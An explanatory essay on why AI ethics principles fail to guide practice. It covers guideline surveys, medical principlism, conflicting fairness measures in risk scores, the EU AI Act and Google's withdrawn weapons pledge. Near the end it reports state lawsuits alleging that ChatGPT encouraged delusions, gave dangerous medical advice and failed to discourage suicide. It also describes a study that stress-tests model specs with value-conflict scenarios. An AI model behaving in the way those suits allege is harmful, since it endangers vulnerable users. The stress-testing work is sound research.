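# The gap between AI ethics principles and practice

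## What AI ethics principles are and what the gap means

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of the values that artificial intelligence should respect, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should protect privacy". Since about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of guidelines, documents that state such principles and sometimes add more detailed requirements. The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between the principles an organisation endorses and what its people build and do.

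A bank that has endorsed fairness must still decide how to use a model that scores each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. Suppose a single cut-off score would approve 60 of every 100 native-born applicants and 40 of every 100 immigrants. The bank could keep that cut-off, because applicants with the same score would then get the same decision. It could lower the cut-off for immigrants until the approval rates match. Or it could adjust the cut-off so that, among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. These policies will usually approve different people, and each has serious defenders who call it the fair one, so the bank can't choose between them just by consulting its principles.

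### How the guidelines multiplied

*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) cites the robotics principles that a British research council issued in 2010 as an early example of AI ethics principles, but most histories start with the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, developed these with attendees of its conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Several thousand researchers and others signed them. Around the same time, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, issued seven principles on the transparency and accountability of algorithms. The University of Montréal published a draft declaration that November, and in December the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, published general principles in a treatise with 250 contributors. In 2018, a committee of the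 UK House of Lords suggested five principles for a code that would cover every sector, and Google published its principles in June. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published theirs in 2019.

Organizations issued AI ethics principles for different reasons. Some principles covered issues that law did not yet regulate. For example, the EU's expert group published its guidelines two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, which came into force only in August 2024. Yilma also finds that some companies wanted internal rules, some bodies hoped to guide engineers, and some campaign groups hoped to influence legislators. These different aims make it harder to judge whether principles work, because a campaign group's document can lead to the law the group wanted even if no engineer reads it.

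The best-known survey, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), dates from the height of this activity. It collected 84 documents, 88% of which had come out after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Issuers in the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country was represented independently. Jobin and colleagues coded the texts and found five principles that each appeared in more than half.

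| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the terms Jobin and colleagues put under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
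| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and solidarity appeared in only six. The issuers also agreed less than the table suggests. Those who called for transparency wanted developers to disclose different things, including source code, the use of data, the limitations of a system and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions were suggested mostly by companies.

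Those counts are now out of date. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents, and Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, started with 730 candidates and kept 436. They dropped 53 they could not obtain, 69 that were drafts or not officially in English, 98 that did not deal with AI and its ethics, and 74 that were not prescriptive in their sense, which excluded binding law as well as pure description. They considered only documents cited by an earlier survey or repository, so 436 is a minimum. It is also a poor measure of growth since 2019, because part of the increase comes from searching more widely. The Council of Europe keeps a longer list, with 595 entries in Gornet and colleagues' comparison, but it also includes laws, standards and tools.

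Nobody seems to keep a running count of AI ethics guidelines any more. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which many surveys drew on, stopped taking submissions in April 2024 for lack of money and is now an archive of 167 guidelines. Voluntary documents still dominate at the international level. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examined 13 AI instruments issued by the EU, the OECD, the UN and similar bodies between January 2018 and August 2025, and only the EU AI Act was a regulation.

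### The list that came from medicine

Many of these lists resemble the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a 1979 textbook by the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They use the principles to reason about medical cases, an approach philosophers call principlism. Respect for autonomy means letting patients make their own decisions, giving them the information to do so, and checking that they understand it. Beneficence is the duty to do good and to prevent or remove harm. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Justice concerns how benefits, risks and costs fall on different people.

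Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, made the link to AI explicit. They counted 47 principles across six prominent sets, including those from Asilomar, Montréal, the IEEE and the House of Lords, and found that most of the content fitted the four principles from medicine. This did not surprise them, because they consider bioethics the area of applied ethics closest to digital ethics. Both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls principlism the most prominent and best-studied approach in applied ethics, which also made it an obvious model for a young field. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* defends the borrowing more philosophically, arguing that Beauchamp and Childress derived their principles from common morality, the basic norms that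 they think all moral people share, and that such norms should apply to a recommender system as much as to a hospital.

Floridi and Cowls added a fifth principle, explicability, to these four. It covers both how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They argue that the other four principles depend on knowing both. People need to understand what a system does to tell whether it is doing good or harm, and to decide sensibly which choices to hand over to it. If it treats someone unjustly, they need to know whom to hold to account. The EU's expert group settled on a very similar list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

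All 47 principles fit into five categories partly because the categories are broad. Floridi and Cowls put privacy under non-maleficence and environmental sustainability under beneficence, while Jobin and colleagues count both separately. Floridi and Cowls also warn that the six documents often use similar words for different things, and that all six came either from global initiatives or from Western liberal democracies. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) add that the convergence might show that many groups independently reached the same view of what matters, or only that they had read the same papers.

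### Specification and balancing

Beauchamp and Childress treat the four principles of medical ethics as starting points that require two further steps before anyone can act on them.

One step is specification, which turns a general principle into a narrower norm for a kind of case. *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics* (Beauchamp, 2003) adds that the narrower norm must keep the original's moral commitment. Respect for autonomy, for example, gives a doctor little direction when a patient can no longer make decisions. Beauchamp and Childress specify it for that case by adding that the doctor should follow the advance directives the patient gave while competent.

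The other step is balancing, which means deciding which principle gives way, and how far, when two conflict. Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, retells an example from the textbook. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later, and whether a colleague could take the patient. If the patient will probably die without her, she stays. Her promise still counts, which is central to the theory. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, traces this idea to the philosopher W. D. Ross, for whom a duty always weighs for or against an act, even when a stronger duty overrides it. Furlan adds that the early editions of the textbook relied on balancing. Beauchamp and Childress later added specification to prevent most conflicts, and kept balancing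 for the rest.

Philosophers dispute how much these steps achieve. Braus points out that two specified norms can still contradict each other, and some critics regard the method as a checklist that people complete with their own intuitions. Its users still reach decisions with it. Beauchamp, for example, concludes that an adult Jehovah's Witness has a reasonable basis for refusing a blood transfusion, and that doctors are morally required to overrule parents who refuse one for their child.

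The lending team has nothing like this. A specification of fairness for its case might be that, among applicants who would repay, approval rates for immigrants and the native-born must not differ by more than two percentage points. To check that, the bank would have to record applicants' birthplaces, and someone would then have to balance fairness against privacy. Writers of AI guidelines adopted medicine's list of principles much more readily than its procedure. Mittelstadt finds that they have mostly produced vague, high-level statements with few specific recommendations.

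### Two different gaps

People use the phrase "principles-to-practice gap" for two problems, and it helps to keep them apart.

Everyone at the bank's Monday meeting may sincerely want to be fair, but the principle does not settle what they should do. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) attributes the gap between principles and practice to this lack of guidance, arguing that frameworks rarely give operational detail about how to curate data, align a model or monitor it after release.

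Now suppose the bank's ethics committee has adopted the two-point rule and told the team to test for it before every release. The test takes two weeks, the release is due on Friday, and the manager ships the model without testing it. This is a gap in action, where everyone knows what the bank's fairness principle requires but nobody does it. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) touches on this gap when it asks what motive a commercial developer has to follow voluntary documents, which describe what is right or good and leave compliance to the reader.

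The two gaps need different remedies. A more detailed rulebook would have helped the team on Monday but not on Friday. An inspector with the power to fine the bank might have stopped Friday's release, but would have had no definite rule to enforce on Monday. Critics often make both complaints together. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026), for example, reports the charge that guidelines are abstract and "toothless", which are separate faults. Evidence doesn't always show which gap is responsible. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* repeats Mittelstadt's finding of little sign that guidelines have changed how people design AI systems, but either gap would produce that result. The two gaps can also reinforce each other, since it is very hard to catch a company breaking a vague enough principle.

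One explanation of the gap in action is ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language to help one's reputation or avoid regulation without changing what one does. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies use soft policy to escape regulation altogether, or to present a social problem as a technical one. Mittelstadt reports a similar charge that many initiatives, particularly industry-sponsored ones, are virtue signalling meant to delay new rules, and finds it "difficult to dismiss".

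However, it is a claim about motive, and publishing a principle while leaving a product unchanged does not prove that motive. The manager who skipped the test may have believed in the bank's principles but had a deadline to meet. Part of Mittelstadt's worry applies even if every company is sincere, because firms' public commitments to ethical principles and self-regulation give policy-makers a reason to hold off on regulation. Europe is at least a partial counterexample, since a binding law followed its voluntary guidelines.

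### What principles are good for

Whittlestone and colleagues, who are among the best-known critics of AI principles, still call agreement on them an important step. Principles condense complicated issues into a few ideas that an engineer, a lawyer and a hospital manager can all understand and discuss. They also work as a public commitment, which can make certain values more prominent in an institution's decisions and show the public what researchers and companies say they stand for. And they can serve as a basis for professional codes, technical standards and law.

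The evidence that principles serve as a basis for legislation is uneven. The EU's path from guidelines to the AI Act is consistent with this use, but Yilma finds it unclear how far the principles of civil society groups have shaped any legislation. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that even legislators who start from principles cannot simply turn them into rules, because principles that seem compatible on a list conflict when applied to a case.

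## Why agreed principles leave conflicts unresolved

Whittlestone and colleagues argue that AI principles are too general to guide action, that they conflict when people apply them, and that different groups interpret the same words differently. Any one of these problems would leave a team without enough guidance, so a defender of principles has to answer all three. Their conclusion is fairly modest, though, since they still see a list of principles as a useful starting point.

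### The three premises

Every set of principles the paper discusses includes some version of the idea that AI should serve "social good" or "the benefit of humanity". Nearly everyone can accept this because it commits them to almost nothing. A government that wants to automate welfare decisions and a campaign group that wants to stop it can both claim to be acting for the benefit of humanity. Stephen Cave, a co-author of the paper, complained in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'* that principles were largely "postponing" ethical debate.

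For contrast, Whittlestone and colleagues mention companies' commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. These are specific enough for outsiders to hold a company to them, but they apply to only one sector and many people reject them. A committee that wants everyone to sign its principles therefore has a reason to keep them vague.

Making a principle precise doesn't stop it from conflicting with others. The House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This principle is precise, but following it in medicine could lead to deaths. Some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors do, but it may be impossible to explain their decisions fully, depending on what counts as a full explanation. A hospital that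 followed the principle could not use a system it was unable to explain, even if all the people involved thought the accuracy was worth the loss of explanation. In effect, the committee decided in advance that explanation always outweighs medical benefit. Whittlestone and colleagues object that the principle fails to acknowledge this trade-off, though they don't claim that explanation should always lose.

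The premise about ambiguous words comes from an older dispute in medical ethics. In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" as a criticism (Annoni 2026, *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*). A principle stated by John Stuart Mill or John Rawls summarizes a whole moral theory, and a reader who is unsure how to apply it can go back to the theory. Clouser and Gert argued that Beauchamp and Childress's four principles have no such theory behind them. They called the principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters", a passage that *AI Ethics beyond Principles* applies to AI. The principle of justice, for example, does not specify what is just. Doctors have to decide that themselves, and two who reach opposite answers can both believe they are following the principle.

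Whittlestone and colleagues think "fairness" in AI is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, a concept whose correct meaning reasonable people dispute because of their wider moral and political views. Groups can also agree on what a value means but disagree about how much it matters. For instance, more individualist cultures may care more about personal privacy than more collectivist ones.

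### When two measures of fairness conflict

Some conflicts arise within a single principle, and simple arithmetic can create them. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in Group B, 20 will. In each group, the tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

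| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The court can call this tool fair because a flag indicates the same risk of reoffending in both groups. But a defendant in Group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar defendant in Group B, and can reasonably call the tool unfair.

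Better engineering would not fix this unless it eliminated wrong flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind it:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The base rate (p) is the share of the group who reoffend.

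The last term of the identity is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, here 0.8. The middle term is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, here 20/80. Multiplying these two terms gives the number of wrong flags per reoffender. The first term, the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender, converts that into the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged. For Group A this gives 50/50 × 20/80 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for Group B, where only the base rate differs, it gives 20/80 × 20/80 × 0.8 = 0.05.

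The conflict therefore disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, since the false positive rate is then zero for both groups. Otherwise the court can equalize false positive rates only by giving up something else. It could require a 20% rate in both groups while still catching 80% of reoffenders, but the tool would then flag 16 non-reoffenders in Group B alongside 16 reoffenders, so only half of its flags there would be correct. Or it could keep flags 80% accurate and lower Group A's false positive rate to 5%, but the tool would then catch only 20% of Group A's reoffenders.

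A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, set off much of this research. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants it rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, ratings that were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates. This imbalance persisted at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

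Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the identity does not determine which measure a court should use. The choice depends partly on what happens to the people a tool flags. If a flag brings a longer sentence, flagging someone wrongly does them serious harm. Some services use risk scores to decide who gets help, and a person the tool misses may then have a stronger complaint than someone it wrongly flags.

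Clouser and Gert believed that a unified moral theory would handle conflicts better than free-standing principles. Their approach, as Annoni sets it out, is to describe a case in terms that everyone can understand, then consider what would follow if everyone knew the act was allowed in such cases. The act is strongly justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree. The choice between fairness measures looks controversial by this test because informed people disagree about it, so a court that adopted the theory would still have to choose. A theory with more definite commitments, such as utilitarianism, might settle the choice, but only for those who accept that theory.

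### Starting from tensions

Whittlestone and colleagues propose starting from the conflicts. They define a tension as any conflict, real or apparent, between important values or goals, where achieving one seems to require giving up the other. They consider four tensions central: using data to improve services versus privacy and autonomy, more accurate decisions versus fair and equal treatment, personalisation versus solidarity and citizenship, and the convenience of automation versus self-actualisation and dignity.

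Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a collaboration between Google DeepMind, an AI company, and the Royal Free Hospital in London. The partners wanted to use AI to detect acute kidney injury earlier, which conflicted with protecting the privacy of patients' data. Both goals appear on most lists of principles, but a hospital cannot work out from such a list how much loss of privacy a given gain in early detection justifies. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest looking for the same conflict in similar cases, working out how to resolve it in specific ones, and using the lessons to write standards. This approach is meant to avoid both treating every case as unique and reasoning from abstract values alone.

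The right response depends on the kind of tension. In a strict trade-off, gaining more of one value means losing some of the other, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Whittlestone and colleagues regard this as a political decision that needs extensive public engagement. Weighing gains against losses can help, but they warn that expressing these as numbers often hides value judgements. Practical tensions, by contrast, exist only because of the limits of current technology or institutions. If engineers could train an equally good kidney-injury detector on records that nobody could trace to a patient, much of the Royal Free's problem would go away. Research can sometimes remove practical tensions, but until it does, a hospital has to either make the trade-off or go without the technology's benefits.

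Strict and practical conflicts can be hard to tell apart. In the reoffending example, the conflict is strict for a court that has an imperfect tool and two groups with different base rates. Over a longer period it may be partly practical, because better housing or drug treatment might bring the rates closer together. The recorded rates may also be misleading if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

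This remedy seems to me better for finding disagreements than for resolving them. "Accuracy versus fair and equal treatment" still contains the word "fair", and the court's difficulty was choosing between two kinds of fairness. Whittlestone and colleagues recognise that some tensions arise within a principle, and they accept that most tensions have no straightforward resolution. For disputes that persist, their follow-up report usefully suggests developing terminology that stops groups from talking past one another. With such terminology, ProPublica and Northpointe could at least have agreed that they were measuring different things.

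### Are principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, draws a much harsher conclusion from similar premises. He calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

One critic calls AI ethics principles "meaningless" because companies can define the key terms to suit themselves. The Montréal principles, for example, call for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but computing produces carbon emissions that harm many of them. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. A company can therefore set its product and business goals first, then choose a definition of "beneficence" that fits them.

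"Isolated" refers to the setting in which people apply the principles. Munn describes a technology industry with a record of sexism and racism, and degree courses in which ethics is an afterthought. He cites a survey of 12 Australian university curricula, which found that they covered professionalism but gave little attention to the good of society. He argues that a code about one product does not address any of these problems. Principles are also "toothless" because breaking them has no consequences. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects, but gave it no power to veto them.

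Munn goes further and calls the enthusiasm for principles dangerous because it takes money and expertise away from better work. He gives no figures for this, and the people who write guidelines might not otherwise be auditing algorithms. Many guidelines already include some of what he would prefer, including transparency, audits and accountability. He also favours breaking ethics down into metrics and discrete goals. That would help with many problems, but a team that wants to measure fairness must first choose a measure, which is the same problem the court faced.

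Defenders of guidelines have a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness. If no tool can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, and the best measure varies with the context, then a principle that named a single measure would be wrong in many of the cases it covered. A general word is therefore right for the overall value, and the guideline can require developers to choose a measure, record why they chose it and disclose the choice. This also makes operationalisation easier, which means turning a principle into requirements that someone can check. Munn thinks operationalisation may be impossible because there is no simple translation from an ethical value to a technical design, but a guideline doesn't have to supply a design as long as a reviewer can tell whether the developer has met its requirements.

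Suppose two companies sell reoffending tools under such a guideline. One decides that a flag should be equally reliable in both groups and publishes its reasons. The other does the same for equal false positive rates. Both have complied. The guideline has some force, because a reviewer can confirm that each company made and published a choice, but a defendant's chance of being wrongly flagged still depends on which tool the court bought.

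So the reply answers Munn's charge but leaves the decision with the developer. That matters more when the people affected can't act on the disclosure. A borrower who dislikes one bank's definition of fairness may be able to apply to another, but a defendant can't take the case to a different court. If the trade-off is strict, Whittlestone and colleagues' view implies that the public should have a say in it, which they don't get if the developer publishes the decision only after making it.

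A guideline could do better by specifying who has to choose, for example a legislature instead of a vendor. It could also set defaults, such as prioritizing accuracy in healthcare and explanation in policing. But then its writers would be doing some of the balancing themselves and would have to defend it to people who would balance differently, which vague wording lets them avoid.

### Principles written for AI models

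AI companies now also write principles for their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Companies use such documents in training, so a contradiction in one can make the training signal inconsistent.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for these contradictions on a large scale. They took a catalogue of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user favoured one of the values. After filtering, more than 410,000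 scenarios remained.

"Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on scenarios in which two values conflict, and scored each response from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

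Companies train their models differently, so disagreement between their models proves little about any one company's document. A more telling test used five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three AI judges read the full Spec and voted on whether each response complied. All five models failed together in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. A further comparison found that this rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. When they read such cases, they found direct contradictions between principles.

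The study also found versions of the other two premises. In some scenarios very different responses all passed, so the Spec did not distinguish better answers from worse ones. The judges used the same text but agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted its wording differently.

The researchers designed the scenarios to produce such conflicts, so these figures don't show how often models face them in ordinary use. A shared failure could also come from poor training on a consistent rule, and "failed" here includes responses that the judges found ambiguous. Still, the Spec contained contradictions even though it was far more detailed than most lists of AI principles.

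OpenAI has since made its guidance more general. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the earlier detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions do not cover.

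"Care" on its own resolves about as few conflicts as "the benefit of humanity", though having fewer detailed rules should reduce contradictions between them. The new Spec gives some help with priorities, since faithfulness to human intent is the foundation and OpenAI sets firm limits around it. That may not be enough for the cloud request, where the user's instruction is clear, but honesty is a reason not to follow it to the letter, and the model has to judge whether the user really wants to mislead the board.

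Unlike a company that gives principles to its engineers, OpenAI can test a model on thousands of such conflicts before release and see how the model resolves them. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version of the Spec. Repeating their test on the new version would show whether five broad values lead to more consistent answers than the detailed rules did.

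## Why principles work better in medicine

Doctors also work with broad principles that conflict and that people interpret differently, yet medicine has got far more use out of them. In 2019 Mittelstadt attributed this to the institutions around the principles. AI development had no comparable institutions.

His thesis is that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. In a 2019 Oxford Internet Institute press release, *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist*, he called the trend towards principles "welcome" but objected to a "simple copy and paste" from medicine. The literal thesis is hard to deny, because nothing guarantees ethical medicine either. The claim worth testing is that principles will achieve less in AI than in medicine because AI lacks four things: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning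 principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

### Aims and duties

Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health. They may disagree about what health means, but Mittelstadt thinks this shared aim lets them reason from principles cooperatively. Professional codes and regulation support the aim with a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. On some accounts, a doctor must even side with the patient against the hospital.

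AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests doctors are expected to put first. Private companies build most AI systems, and the people subject to a system often want different things from the people who make it. For example, an engineer who builds a bank's lending model works for the bank, whose main duty is to its shareholders, and nobody has to put the loan applicant first. Balancing fairness against profit then becomes a contest between opposed interests, and the applicant usually has no part in the decision.

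Medicine is a business too. Hospitals have to stay solvent, and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt replies that the similarity to AI development is superficial, because strict regulation stops these organisations from sacrificing patients to profit. That is reasonable, but it means the difference in aims depends partly on a difference in law. If regulation restrains a drug company, the company doesn't have to share its patients' aims, and an AI company under similar regulation might not have to share its users' aims either. A sense of duty probably still matters where regulation can't reach, such as in a consultation that no inspector attends.

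A fiduciary duty would also be harder to write for AI. A doctor usually treats one patient at a time, but the developer of a tool that predicts reoffending affects both defendants, who suffer if it flags them wrongly, and future victims of crime, who suffer if it misses someone who goes on to reoffend. A duty to put affected people first wouldn't settle whose interests take priority when they conflict.

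### History and norms

Doctors have been working out what good practice requires since the Hippocratic Oath. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duty to help. Respect for patients' decisions came later, and some of the largest changes followed atrocities. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code in 1947. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Abuses there and in other studies led to the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out ethical principles for research on people.

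In 2019, AI had no comparable record. Its developers came from many disciplines. Mittelstadt found the IEEE and ACM codes short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms. Software engineering also had no well-defined standard of care, the level of competence a court can expect of a professional.

This may only show that AI is a young field. The National Research Act came 127 years after the American Medical Association's first code, and it was prompted by the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI may not have had a comparable scandal yet. If so, the contrast should fade as scandals accumulate and developers learn from them.

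Mittelstadt accepts that stronger standards could emerge, but he gives reasons to expect slow progress that are unrelated to the field's age. A surgeon can often see what went wrong and who suffered, while AI developers may never learn about the harm their systems cause, and even when they do, they can rarely trace it to one person's decision. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants, for instance, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records can't reveal all of the model's mistakes. Scandals don't automatically turn into norms either, and after the Tuskegee syphilis study, it took a law passed by Congress to strengthen protections for research subjects.

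### From a principle to a rule

Whittlestone and colleagues called fairness an essentially contested concept, a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. Mittelstadt thinks the same of "dignity" and other abstract words in AI guidelines. A contested concept differs from a vague one. If two engineers disagree about what counts as a "large" dataset, they can pick a number and carry on. But if the bank defines fairness as giving the same decision to everyone with the same score, a critic who cares about equal approval rates will still say the bank is wrong about fairness.

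Medicine has contested concepts too. Doctors who all accept "do no harm" still disagree about assisted dying, so contested concepts alone can't explain why principles work better in medicine. But medicine has a way to reach answers doctors can act on despite the disagreement. Ethics committees and professional boards assess hard cases, and hospitals write policies. On the ward, doctors rely on these policies and on precedents much more than on explicit reasoning from the four principles.

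Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the narrower norms people draw from it. Suppose everyone at the bank agrees that AI should be fair. One team concludes that approval rates among applicants who would repay must be similar across groups. Another concludes that applicants with the same score must get the same decision. If agreement on fairness were enough to justify a norm, it would justify both of these, but the bank usually can't follow both. Choosing between them requires some further justification, which the staff haven't agreed on.

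The same problem arises at the next step. A team that wants similar approval rates still has to explain why it accepts a gap of two percentage points but not three, and why it compares people by birthplace instead of citizenship. Each step involves a further judgement about values or the facts of the case, so each needs its own defence. Most of the 84 guidelines in Jobin and colleagues' survey mention fairness, but that lends almost no support to a two-point rule.

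Agreement on the principle does rule out norms that nobody could reasonably call fair, such as refusing every immigrant. But most disputes that reach an ethics committee are between norms that people could reasonably call fair.

Principles don't entail specific rules in medicine either. Respect for autonomy, for example, doesn't entail any particular rule about advance directives. But medicine has institutions with the authority to defend and revise such a rule. AI had methods such as value-sensitive design, which brings the values of affected people into the design process. Mittelstadt notes that researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities, and that companies may drop them because they take time and money. The methods also organise a discussion without showing how well the finished product reflects a given value.

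The European Union has since tried to translate principles into practice on a large scale, but progress has been slow. Technical standards are meant to spell out the general requirements of the EU AI Act, and a company that meets an official standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one. The first standard, on quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The standard is useful, but a company could be well managed and still not know how large a gap in approval rates is fair.

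### Accountability in 2019 and now

A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so an engineer expelled by the ACM can keep working. Mittelstadt acknowledged that data protection law already covered some harms, but thought stronger accountability for AI was unlikely in the near term. Accountability has changed more since 2019 than the other conditions he based his argument on.

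The EU AI Act now applies in part. The European Parliament gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU law regulates |

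The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready. These rules matter most for the examples here. A European bank that released an untested lending model today could break data protection or discrimination law, but not yet the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks those rules demand too much and complains that the delay only postponed them. Critics who want stronger rules could make the same complaint.

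Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

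Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws. In a malpractice case, a court compares a doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done. In their central charge against OpenAI, the states instead compare the company's claims with its products, so the charge doesn't depend on AI developers having a professional standard of care. The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. A voluntary promise may therefore gain some legal force once a company breaks it, though the courts haven't ruled yet. The suits also give other companies a reason to promise less.

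### Google's promise on weapons

If principles fail mainly because they are vague, a specific promise should work better. Google made such a promise in June 2018, when it published seven principles and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

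Google made this promise under pressure from its staff. It had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership and dozens resigned.

The promise probably had some effect. Google's cloud division said it would "not pursue certain types of government contracts", although nobody outside the company knows how much business it turned down. The weapons pledge was still in Google's *AI Principles* in May 2024. In February 2025, Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the pledge and the rest of the list of forbidden applications with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies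 should lead its development. It still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, and no outside body could penalise Google for dropping it. In 2018 the company had left itself room to change the pledge by stating "a willingness to adapt our approach". A doctor can't rewrite the conditions of a medical licence. Consumer protection law might not help much, because a company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer deceiving anyone about it. The pledge's specific wording made the change easy to notice but didn't prevent it.

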